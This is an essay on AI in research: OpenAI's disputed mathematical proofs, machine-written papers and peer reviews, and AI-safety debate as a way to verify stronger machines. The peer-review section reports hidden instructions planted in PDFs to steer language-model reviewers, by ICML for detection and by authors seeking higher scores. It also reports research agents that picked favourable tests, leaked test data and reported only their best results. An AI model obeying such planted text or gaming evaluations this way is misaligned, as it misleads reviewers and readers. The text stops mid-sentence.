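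The Declaration says companies that work with mathematicians should meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other and let their employees speak openly about company policy, but it gives companies little reason to comply. Authors have to follow a journal's rules to publish in it, whereas a company can announce a proof on its own website. The working group conceded that mathematicians have no recognised role in corporate decisions. Jim Portegies, who convened the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that companies often keep important details private. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but did not publish its methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later.

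Over the summer OpenAI announced ten advances made with Astra, which it had not yet released. Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?* notes that the company published a statement on its responsibility to mathematicians at the same time. Experts then read the nearly 250-page paper and told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI's press release had claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Lean could not have found this fault, because missing citations do not affect whether a proof is valid.

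### Navier–Stokes: believed but not understood

OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September. According to The Next Web, the equations in the solution break down for a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated computing cost of $6 million to $10 million, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*.

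The written proof was 166 pages long. Few mathematicians thought it was wrong, because OpenAI had also released a Lean proof that compiled. But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the paper was "not written for humans" and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. James Maynard said mathematicians had found it very difficult to gain any understanding from it.

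These specialists believed the theorem because Lean had checked a proof of it, and they relied on the paper for the ideas. In October, Bastounis and colleagues showed that the paper's argument did not match the Lean proof, so anyone who had worked through the paper in September had studied an argument that no computer had checked.

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed forcing, one of the main ideas the AI used, and Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, who later announced the Riemann proof. Buckmaster and Alpöge used several AI tools, including OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster believes OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted, but the company denies using their prompts or proofs. He also said that OpenAI's announcement forced him to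 publish preliminary results before they were well written, so his papers were harder to read too.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without OpenAI's records. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argued that mathematicians should demand an account of how an AI system reached a proof, just as scientists expect an account of how an experiment was done. One reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document where their ideas came from, and that anyone can confirm a computer-checked proof. Woit replied that he was less concerned with repeating the work than with helping mathematicians understand the new tools.

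On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. In passages quoted by Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, they wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching understanding. They complained that companies announced solutions too hastily to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. They also warned that ideas from AI would never become fully alive without mathematicians willing to develop them.

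Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy for understanding, because the person who solved it had almost always understood something new and could explain it. Universities could therefore reward solutions and expect to get understanding as well. They can no longer expect this when a company can buy a solution for a few million dollars, even if the solution is correct.

### An advisory group and 722 manuscripts

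On 21 September OpenAI said that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* also announced that the company was working with an outside group, AGMAI, on how to release them. According to AGMAI, OpenAI had approached some of its members about an advisory board, and they agreed with the company to form an independent group instead. The nine members, who include Maynard's Oxford colleague Ulrike Tillmann and the physicist Edward Witten, take no payment from AI companies and have no power over the companies' decisions. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, wrote that the members had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public, apart from ordinary confidentiality requirements.

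AGMAI asked mathematicians how to release AI-generated mathematics responsibly and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), on 29 September. They start from the norm that authors should understand their argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Mathematicians with major results also give seminars and answer colleagues' questions. A person can now use AI to obtain an argument without being able to do any of this.

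AGMAI's first request was that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reported that the group feared a two-tier system in which AI companies got ahead of everyone else. Its advice to companies that went ahead anyway included naming the model and publishing the prompts.

OpenAI went ahead a week later, on 6 October, and published 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results. Woit (2026) reports in *Slopocalypse* that they came from an attempt on about 4,000 open problems. If each group corresponds to one problem, about 9% of the problems led to a published result.

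Readers could judge the results better if they knew what happened on the other 91% of problems. Suppose the model wrote 350 correct proofs, and OpenAI's checks caught 99% of the false ones. If the model also wrote false proofs for the remaining 3,650 problems, about 37 would get through, and nearly one in ten published proofs would be false. If it wrote only 50 false proofs and gave up on the other problems, probably none would get through.

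A proof assistant can remove most of this uncertainty for the results it covers. OpenAI said it had formalised about 300 main results, which would cover about four-fifths of the 372 groups if each has one main result. For the rest, readers had only the written argument and whatever vetting OpenAI had done.

The vetting had missed some simple mistakes. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one of them also affected the other two. It revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, assumptions and citations, as Mint reported, citing Retraction Watch. These 17 manuscripts were 2.4% of the total, and the share with errors is probably higher, because nobody could have read most of the others so quickly.

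If two referees spent 40 hours each on every manuscript, reviewing the whole set would take about 58,000 hours, or some 29 working years. Many manuscripts would need more than 40 hours. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, said in Information Age (2026) that a senior colleague had found one of his favourite problems among those solved, but he thought the paper was so unintelligible that a journal editor would have thrown it away. Lee also asked ChatGPT about one of the high-profile results, and the reply described it as "a serious hallucination". That reply shows little about whether the proof is right, since a model's assessment of a proof also needs checking.

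Some of the results would have made a mathematician's career. For example, OpenAI claimed a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a known estimate by not much more than *x*^½. The weaker version allows a larger fixed power, such as *x*^0.99, as long as it is below 1. In *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*, Roberts quotes Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers, as saying that a human who proved the weaker version would win "an instant Fields Medal". Six weeks later, when mathematicians had barely begun to learn from that proof, Alpöge announced the proof of the full hypothesis. The full hypothesis implies the weaker one, but mathematicians had not read its proof.

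The release divided mathematicians. The Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called it "a demonstration of power" rather than of scholarship. AHM (2026) urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?* reported that Terence Tao had called on colleagues to abandon such projects, but its evidence is that he shared the Association's statement, and he may not have endorsed every part of it.

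OpenAI followed some of the advice on openness. It published a log of changes to the papers and has promised support for workshops and conferences where researchers can examine the results. But it withheld the model's name and the prompts, as Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* noted. AGMAI said it was up to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had followed its recommendations. Woit found this hard to understand, because he thought AGMAI was in the best position to judge. He has a point, at least about the private model and the missing prompts, which AGMAI could have assessed without any mathematical judgement.

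### The Yang–Mills committee

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It released the model's output for a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in any number of dimensions. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction. OpenAI gave the Yang–Mills proof only to a committee of physicists.

OpenAI had asked David Gross, a Nobel laureate at the University of California, Santa Barbara, to form the committee. Троицкий вариант's *AI штурмует теорию Янга — Миллса* (2026) lists the four people he recruited: Michael Douglas and Arthur Jaffe of Harvard, Igor Klebanov of Princeton and Nikita Nekrasov of Stony Brook. Jaffe helped found the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, and wrote the institute's official description of the problem with Witten.

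AGMAI, whose members include Witten, called for the proof's immediate release. In a passage quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), the group argued that understanding should develop in the open, with equal access for everyone. OpenAI had said it was waiting to complete the Lean version, and now that it had, AGMAI saw "no scientific reason" for further delay.

The committee meanwhile compared the Lean code with the problem. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the code's definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the code agreed with the informal treatment. A week later they released the code but withheld the written proof, which they admitted they did not fully understand.

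Leaving the steps to Lean was reasonable, because five people can examine a statement and its definitions much faster than a million lines of code. But Woit objected that the theorem, even if correct, was a kind the prize problem excludes.

His objection concerns compactness arguments. Mathematicians can approximate Yang–Mills theory on a grid of points, then make the grid finer and larger. If the approximations stay within certain bounds, some sequence of them must approach a limit, but the argument doesn't identify that limit. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay within bounds and contain one sequence that approaches 1 and another that approaches −1. Different sequences of approximations could likewise lead to different theories, and a limit could even be a theory in which particles never interact.

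The official description makes an exception if other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the standard axioms and a mass gap, meaning that every particle in the theory has at least some minimum mass. Woit said that OpenAI had shown neither a mass gap nor anything comparable. Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* reported that the accompanying paper acknowledged that the work did not prove that there is a mass gap or that the limit for infinite space is unique.

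The committee's statement of 25 November answers part of this. Douglas and colleagues said that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed. If the tests are good, they rule out OpenAI having constructed some other theory by accident. The committee might also argue that passing them establishes enough about the limit to satisfy the official description, but it did not make that argument in the statement or mention Woit's objection. So Woit's criticism of OpenAI's claim about the prize still stands, even if the theorem is correct and important.

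Witten told Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone". It builds on work Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and Witten thought ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. He did not think the mass gap was close to being solved, because there is no comparable earlier work for a model to draw on.

The committee used the same statement to defend its secrecy. It had not asked for OpenAI's proof, and thought it had a responsibility to check the claim before distributing it. During the check, it had found a theorem that was too weak and earlier work that lacked proper credit. The committee argued that a short, fixed delay would let similar groups explain what such material does and does not establish when they release it. It compared the delay to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds submissions for moderation.

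The comparison leaves out that arXiv holds a paper before making it public, whereas OpenAI had already announced its result. While the committee worked, nobody else could test the claim. With a warning on the files, readers would have known that the material was unchecked, and experts could still have looked for faults.

The committee did not insist on its policy, agreeing that a group should not set the rules it applies. It said it would not delay further releases while physicists discussed the question. On 25 November it published everything it still held, marked as unassessed, with a list of known problems. Woit soon pointed out that OpenAI's "unified completion" of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, had no Higgs field, which physicists need to explain why many particles have mass. He could have said so a month earlier if the material had been public.

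### Knowing that and knowing why

The sums of the first few odd numbers are squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9 and 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A short calculation shows that this always works. If the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², adding the next one, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1 = (*n* + 1)². A reader can check every step and still wonder what odd numbers have to do with squares.

A floor of square tiles shows the connection between odd numbers and squares. To enlarge a square from *n* tiles on each side to *n* + 1, a builder adds *n* tiles along one edge, *n* along an adjacent edge and one in the corner. That makes 2*n* + 1, the next odd number. Someone who understands this can try it with a cube of bricks and find that layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 bricks add up to 4³. Lean would accept a formal version of either proof for squares, but the tiles make it much easier to guess the result for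 cubes.

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston thought the computer proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial because it did not give people the understanding they wanted from a proof. He thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true.

Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who works on quantum information, had the same difficulty with one of OpenAI's proofs. The proof concerned parallel repetition, the question of how much harder a game becomes when players must win many copies of it at once. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen asks whether some broader theory would have made the approach obvious, what else the techniques could prove, and what the proof reveals about quantum information. "I have no idea," he writes. He put such questions to ChatGPT for about an hour and found its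 mixture of jargon from different fields frustrating.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls human understanding the product of mathematical work and theorems its residue. This view undervalues theorems when people need to know only whether a statement is true. The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters to anyone who relied on the hypothesis, even if they never learn how the proof works, and the same is true of the Riemann proof. But physicists already used Yang–Mills theory with confidence, so proving that it exists changes little for them unless the proof also teaches them something. An unreadable proof is most useful when people were in real doubt about the answer or when much other work depended on it.

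An unreadable proof can also discourage people from looking for a better one. Thurston said that early in his career he proved many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but wrote them up in a way that outsiders found hard to follow. Within a few years, mathematicians were advising each other to avoid the field because he was solving all its open problems. He thought plenty of interesting questions remained when people left. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas and helping others use them.

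Machines might produce the same effect in hundreds of fields at once. Buckmaster said that OpenAI's October release had wiped out the research programmes of many early-career mathematicians. If they move elsewhere, there may be nobody left who wants to turn the proofs into something others can use.

In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how the profession should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends changing academic incentives as the value of different kinds of work changes, and creating more ways to publish explanations, databases and interactive work. It says formal proof should supplement existing practice. Under these proposals, a young mathematician could get credit for making a machine's proof understandable, which would give people a reason to stay in a field after a machine had solved its famous problem.

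AI may help mathematicians explain these proofs. Within hours after the Yang–Mills committee released the Lean code, other groups were using AI agents to write accounts of the proof. Such accounts may misrepresent the code or be just as hard to follow. But mathematicians can test whether an account has taught them something by using its ideas to prove a new theorem, and Lean can check their proof.

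## What happens to peer review when machines write papers and reviews?

Mathematicians who could not follow a machine's proof could still check its steps with Lean. Most fields have no program like Lean, so they rely on referees, who can't read much faster than they used to. Submissions to ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026, according to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). AI probably explains only part of this increase.

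### When writing gets cheaper than checking

In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, Ma (2026) argues that the work of writing a paper used to act as a rough filter. Producing something that looked like research took expertise, data and months of effort, which put off most people who had nothing to report. AI has removed much of that work, but far less of the work of checking the result. Authors also only have to write a paper once, whereas every referee has to work out afresh which evidence is supposed to support which claim.

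Suppose a publication is worth $5,000 to an author, and a paper with no scientific merit has a 20% chance of getting past the referees. Submitting it is then worth $1,000 on average. That doesn't justify spending two months writing the paper, but it easily justifies paying $50 to generate it by machine, and the author can generate and submit another the next day.

Call a paper sound if its evidence supports its conclusions. A journal receives 1,000 papers, of which 20% are sound, and its referees pass 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the others. Now suppose that unsound submissions multiply until only 5% of papers are sound:

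| | Sound papers submitted | Unsound papers submitted | Sound papers passed | Unsound papers passed | Share of passed papers that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 200 | 800 | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| After | 200 | 3,800 | 160 | 760 | 17% |

The referees are as good as before, but readers of the journal now have much less reason to believe what it prints. Sound papers also become harder to publish. If the journal has room for only 320 papers and chooses at random among those that pass, about 56 will be sound, down from 160.

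To bring the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 50%, referees would have to pass only 4.2% of unsound papers instead of 20%. Having a second, independent set of referees review the papers that passed the first round would raise the share to 46%. But the journal would then need 4,920 assessments instead of 1,000, and it would reject 72 of the 200 sound papers instead of 40. These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured what share of submissions is sound.

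### Papers by machines

Pangram, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, ran it on the roughly 19,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another large machine-learning conference. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that 61% of the papers were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half machine-written. Papers with more machine-written text got lower scores. But these figures concern only the wording, and a researcher may run careful experiments and then let a model write them up.

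Some developers have tried to get papers accepted when a machine also did the research. Sakana sent three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One scored above the threshold for acceptance, and the company withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. Another company, Intology, reported that the main conference of ACL, which covers language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. People had helped prepare that manuscript and answer the referees.

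Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that an acceptance is weak evidence that a system is reliable, because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Even if a developer reports the results of all three papers it submitted, a single acceptance shows little. If each paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of the three would be accepted about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

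Another test used papers that two groups of researchers had written but not yet made public, one on the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when a model's data have changed. Each group gave its research question, without its findings, to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further computing power for experiments. Members of each group then graded the agent's paper as conference referees would. The papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

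The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. They started with hypotheses much like the researchers' but dropped them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal would work. Its grader called this "proof by example". Both agents had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

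Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that a machine had written them, and may have preferred their own approach. But a second model running on different software failed in much the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

The graders had spent months on the same question, but an ordinary referee has a few hours and sees only the manuscript, which can hide what the machine did. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation of two open-source systems for automated research. The systems sometimes chose tests that favoured their own methods, let test data leak into training, or reported only the best of several results. The evaluators needed the code and the logs to find these faults, which are easy to miss in the finished papers.

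### Reviews by machines

Pangram also checked the reviews at ICLR 2026. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reports that Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University suspected that a machine had written some of the reviews he received, and asked for help on social media. Pangram classified 15,899 reviews (21%) as fully machine-generated, and more than half as having some machine involvement. ICLR let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, but having AI write the whole review could breach its code of ethics.

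As a control, Emi ran the detector on ICLR's reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It classified about one in 10,000 as heavily edited by AI and none as fully generated. So the 15,899 probably include very few reviews that people wrote without any AI.

The control can't show how the detector classifies reviews by people who form their own opinions and then ask a model to polish the wording, because nobody was doing that with ChatGPT in 2022. Kim and colleagues cite tests on about 50,000 reviews in which five detectors often labelled polished human reviews as machine-written. The 21% figure, which comes from a company testing its own product, is therefore stronger evidence that AI worded the reviews than that it judged the papers. Reviews with more machine involvement gave higher scores, and Emi takes this as a sign that reviewers were delegating their judgement too. Another explanation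 is that lenient or hurried reviewers are more likely to use AI.

ICML ran an experiment in 2026 that helps separate these explanations. It banned some reviewers from using language models at all and let the others use them to understand papers and polish text, but not to judge the work. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs that would make a language model include two specific phrases in its review. They estimated the chance of even one false alarm among some 53,000 reviews at about 1 in 10,000. They caught 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers, and rejected 497 submissions as a result.

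The hidden phrases exposed about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban. This is a minimum, since the method misses anyone who pasted in text instead of uploading the PDF. In an anonymous survey afterwards, which excluded anyone already caught, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model. Pangram's software classified only about half of a sample of reviews under the ban as human-written, but the rest probably include reviews by people who only used a model to tidy their English.

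The organisers also applied the ban to a random tenth of the papers whose authors would accept either policy. They accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others in that group, and average scores were almost identical. The experiment could have missed an effect of machine involvement on scores, because many reviewers ignored the ban. By Pangram's count, the ban raised the share of human-written reviews from 37% to 59%, a difference of about one review in five. If machine involvement added a quarter of a point to a score, on a scale from 1 to 6, the averages would differ by only about 0.05, which is close to the smallest difference the experiment could detect.

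### How well machines referee

For *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two language models scored 100 papers from ICLR 2025 on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and asked for new scores:

| Change | Average effect on the score |
|---|---|
| A note that the paper came from a leading laboratory | +0.25 |
| A note that it came from a little-known institution | −0.72 |
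| More cautious wording of the main claims | −0.39 |
| A confident reply to the criticisms, with no new evidence | +0.53 |

Human reviewers also favour famous authors, as the experiment with Vernon Smith's finance paper showed, and conferences can hide names from both human and machine reviewers. The response to confident replies is harder to prevent, because authors' replies are supposed to change a referee's mind. No score fell after an empty reply, but the experiment did not include replies with good evidence. A referee that responded much more strongly to those would still be of some use.

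Authors can also manipulate a machine referee. In 2025 readers found papers containing invisible instructions for language models to review them favourably, and later tests showed that such instructions can raise scores. ICML's hidden phrases exploited the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also moved some scores slightly by giving the models a slanted summary of related research. Conferences can search for hidden text, but a slanted summary would be harder to detect.

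*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) notes that language models' reviews agree only weakly with human judgements. That is a reason for caution, but human committees disagree with one another so often that weak agreement alone doesn't show whether the models or the humans are wrong.

Some trials of machine reviewing have gone better. AAAI, another AI conference, added one clearly labelled machine review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system examined each paper in stages, ran code to test calculations, searched the literature and criticised its own draft. It finished all the reviews within a day, at less than $1 per paper. On published papers with planted errors, it found many more of the errors than a model simply asked for a review.

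Ma doubts that better AI alone can fix the cost imbalance, partly because someone still has to run a better checker on each paper. The AAAI trial suggests that doing so is now cheap, so the main uncertainty is how many serious errors the checker misses.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, AAAI's authors and reviewers rated the machine reviews well above the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought the machine reviews overemphasized minor problems and were more likely to contain technical errors themselves. The survey was voluntary, and respondents' impressions may not match the reviews' accuracy. An earlier experiment at another conference found that people gave higher ratings to reviews padded with useless text, and AAAI's respondents complained that the machine reviews were too long.

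There is also some direct evidence that models can notice flaws that people miss. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews caught a planted flaw, while GPT-4 could find certain flaws.

A machine can also help by giving reviewers feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a system that sent ICLR reviewers comments on more than 20,000 of their reviews, chosen at random. About 27% of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews, adopting 12,222 suggestions in all. Evaluators who did not know which reviews had received comments found the revised ones more informative. The reviewers could ignore any comment they disagreed with, so a bad suggestion did little harm.

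### Three referees or one referee three times

Suppose each referee misses half of the serious flaws in a paper. If three referees err independently, all three will miss a given flaw 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Three copies of one model that always miss the same flaws will miss 50%, the same as a single copy.

Copies of the same model would probably miss many of the same flaws, but not all, since a model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the model never notices 40% of flaws, and each copy independently misses one in six of the others. One copy would miss half of all flaws (0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.5), three copies would miss 40.3%, and a hundred would still miss 40%. One copy and one person who independently misses half of the flaws would together miss only 25%.

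Authors can use the same model before they submit. If they fix everything it finds in one pass, 50 of every 100 original flaws remain, and the model can't detect 40 of those. When the conference then runs the model as a referee, it will find about 8 of the remaining 50, or one in six, even though it caught half of the flaws in tests.

Using different models may not solve this, since the hundreds of language models in the comparison described earlier often made the same mistakes. Human reviewers also become less independent when they consult the same few models. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini made up about 53%, 23% and 15% of the tools that ICML's reviewers named. On those figures, two reviewers who each used one tool would have chosen the same one about 36% of the time.

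It is less clear how often people and machines miss the same flaws. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites a study in which 31% of GPT-4's comments on papers from *Nature* journals, and 39% on ICLR papers, matched a human reviewer's. Two human reviewers overlapped about as much. But this overlap doesn't show how much both missed. In AAAI's survey, 47% of reviewers and senior committee members said the machine had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had overlooked something a person would probably have caught. These answers suggest that machines and people miss different things, but they are opinions, and nobody knows which flaws both missed.

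### Proposals for reform

In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) want to limit how much any one assessment can decide. Referees can check whether a paper reports its methods completely, but they can't yet know how important it will prove, so even good referees will often disagree. Wang and colleagues propose that the person who criticises a paper should not also turn that criticism into a recommendation. Someone else would first check whether the evidence supports the criticism, and the paper's authors could challenge it. The record would show which influential reviews later turned out to be poorly supported.

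This would help most against careless reviews, including generated ones, but it would add work to a system already short of reviewers. ICML's main track had 90,822 reviews in 2026. Checking each for half an hour would take about 45,000 hours, or roughly 23 years of full-time work for one person. AAAI applied part of the idea with less work by letting its machine reviews criticise papers but not score them or recommend a decision.

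Ma would shift some of the work of checking to authors, who would submit a "blueprint" with each paper. This diagram would link every claim to its evidence and assumptions, so that referees could examine one link at a time. If a blueprint takes an author ten hours and saves each careful reader two, it saves time overall once more than five readers have used it. A machine can draw a plausible diagram as easily as it writes a plausible paper, so blueprints would deter mass submission less than they might seem to. Their main benefit would be to make false links easier to find.

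Other requirements and limits are harder for authors to get around by using AI. ICML requires qualified authors to review other people's papers, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has introduced annual limits on submissions per author. In October 2025, arXiv's computer-science section stopped accepting survey articles that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so easy to write.

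In *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem*, Dougherty and Kiesler (2026) propose that software handle routine checks, such as confirming that every cited paper exists, while people make judgements, such as whether the findings matter. Invented references are common enough to make automated checks worthwhile. Dougherty and Kiesler cite an analysis that found about 147,000 in 2025 alone, across four large collections of papers.

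Deciding whether the evidence supports the conclusions is the hardest part of refereeing, and it is difficult to place on either side of this line because it takes judgement but is also where referees most need help. Reviewers also find such lines hard to keep to. At ICML, 36.5% of reviewers allowed limited use of language models admitted using them in at least one way that the policy prohibited.

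Routine checks could still make a large difference at the journal with 4,000 submissions. If software removed 80% of the unsound papers and only 2% of the sound ones before refereeing, 196 sound and 760 unsound papers would remain. The referees would then pass 157 sound and 152 unsound papers, bringing the share of accepted papers that are sound back to 51%. But the unsound papers that get past the software may also be the hardest for people to spot. If referees passed 40% of those instead of 20%, the share would be only 34%.

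Mo proposes automated checks on everything, human inspection of a random sample, and full review for important claims. Sampling is especially useful against mass submission. If a journal audits 5% of papers, including their code and logs, an author who submits one paper has a 5% chance of an audit, while an author who submits 20 has a 64% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). The risk of an audit deters authors only if the journal can identify and penalise them.

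### What conferences and journals had adopted by late 2026

Most venues had rules for reviewers, though the rules differed widely. Kim and colleagues sort the policies of 2025 and 2026 into four groups:

| Reviewers' use of language models | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | CVPR 2026, ECCV 2026 |
| Help with language only | CHI, *Nature*, *PNAS* |
| Help with background or concepts too | NeurIPS 2025, TMLR, ACL Rolling Review |
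| No specific prohibitions, but disclosure and responsibility | ICLR 2026, COLM 2026 |

All of them expected reviewers to form their own judgements and take responsibility for their reviews, and restricted the sharing of confidential manuscripts. *Nature*, for example, did not let reviewers put manuscripts into unsecured or public AI tools.

The rules for authors were changing too. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computing research, stopped requiring authors to disclose that AI had helped with the writing, but they had to describe in detail how they used it in the research itself, for example to design experiments or collect data.

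Some venues were also testing machine reviewers. TMLR compared several on how well they judged whether a paper is sound, and was putting one into use. NeurIPS 2026 randomly assigned volunteers to review without AI, with AI however they chose, or with AI in a set format. EMNLP, a conference on language technology, showed machine reviews only to authors, and only after they had replied to their human reviewers.

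## Can people check a stronger machine by making it defend its claims?

A journal referee usually gets a finished manuscript and a few hours to read it. Someone who can question the author, choosing each question after hearing the last answer, may learn more from the same amount of work. Computer scientists have studied this kind of questioning since the 1980s as interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can do only a modest amount of computation and has no reason to trust the prover, but it can check the prover's answers without knowing how the prover works.

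### Questions the prover cannot anticipate

Suppose a prover makes the false claim from the earlier Lean example, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The verifier could multiply out the right-hand side, but it is quicker to pick a whole number from 1 to 1,000 at random and calculate both sides. If she picks 10, the left side is 891 and the right side is 1,089, so the claim is false. The two sides agree only when *x* is 1 or −1, so a random pick exposes the error 999 times in 1,000. The same test works on polynomials too long for anyone to multiply out, provided she picks from a large enough range.

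The prover has to commit to its claim before the verifier picks a number. If the prover could predict that she would pick 1, it could get this false claim accepted.

The test is powerful because one algebraic mistake changes the result at almost every value of *x*. Most mistakes are harder to detect. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes a conference organiser who wants to know whether an AI's schedule contains any clashes. If the schedule has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one, checking a requirement at random has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the problem. After 100 different checks, the organiser still has only an even chance of having found it, and would need to check all 200 to be sure the schedule has no clashes.

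Interactive proofs get around this by rewriting a claim so that an error anywhere shows up almost everywhere. In 1992, Adi Shamir published a proof that this is possible for every problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, however long the computer takes. In theory, a machine could convince a weak verifier that White wins from a given chess position without the verifier going through the lines of play, but even an honest machine would have to do an impossible amount of calculation. The rewriting also works only on exact mathematical claims, so it can't be used to check whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour.

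Human verifiers also make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that each extra check makes it harder for a false claim to get through but gives a true claim another chance to fail. Suppose each check catches a false claim half the time and wrongly fails a true claim 3% of the time. Five checks would let through 3% of false claims and reject 14% of true ones, while ten would let through 0.1% and reject 26%. Zhang and colleagues have so far run simulations only with language models in both roles. Answers that survived the questioning without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

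### Two machines and a judge

A person may not know which questions to ask. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving that job to a second machine. Two machines answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. One machine can win only if the other loses, so exposing the other's mistakes helps it win. Irving and colleagues wanted to use the verdicts to train machines to give answers they could defend, but people could also use a debate to test a single answer.

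Suppose a machine claims that 1,024 numbers add up to 51,207, when the true total is 51,200. A second machine, the challenger, disputes this. The first machine must then state a subtotal for each half of the list, and the two must add up to 51,207. At least one subtotal must be wrong, because two correct ones would add up to 51,200. The challenger names a wrong one, and the first machine must split that half in the same way. Each turn halves the disputed part of the list. After ten turns, the first machine has stated a false value for a single number, and a judge looks that number up.

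The judge has done ten small additions and looked at one number. A list of a million numbers would need only twenty turns. If the original total had been right, the first machine could have given correct subtotals throughout, and the challenger would have ended up disputing a correct number.

Debate also helps people check a claim that White wins from a given chess position. A sceptic who plays Black and loses to the machine learns little, but if an equally strong machine plays Black and still loses, that is much better evidence that White would also win in the lines nobody played. Irving and colleagues make the same point about Go, where even a novice can count the final score.

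They also worked out how much a debate could achieve in theory. Let *q* be a question and *H* the judge's verdict, which the judge must reach in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. The judge can then settle more questions as the machines say more:

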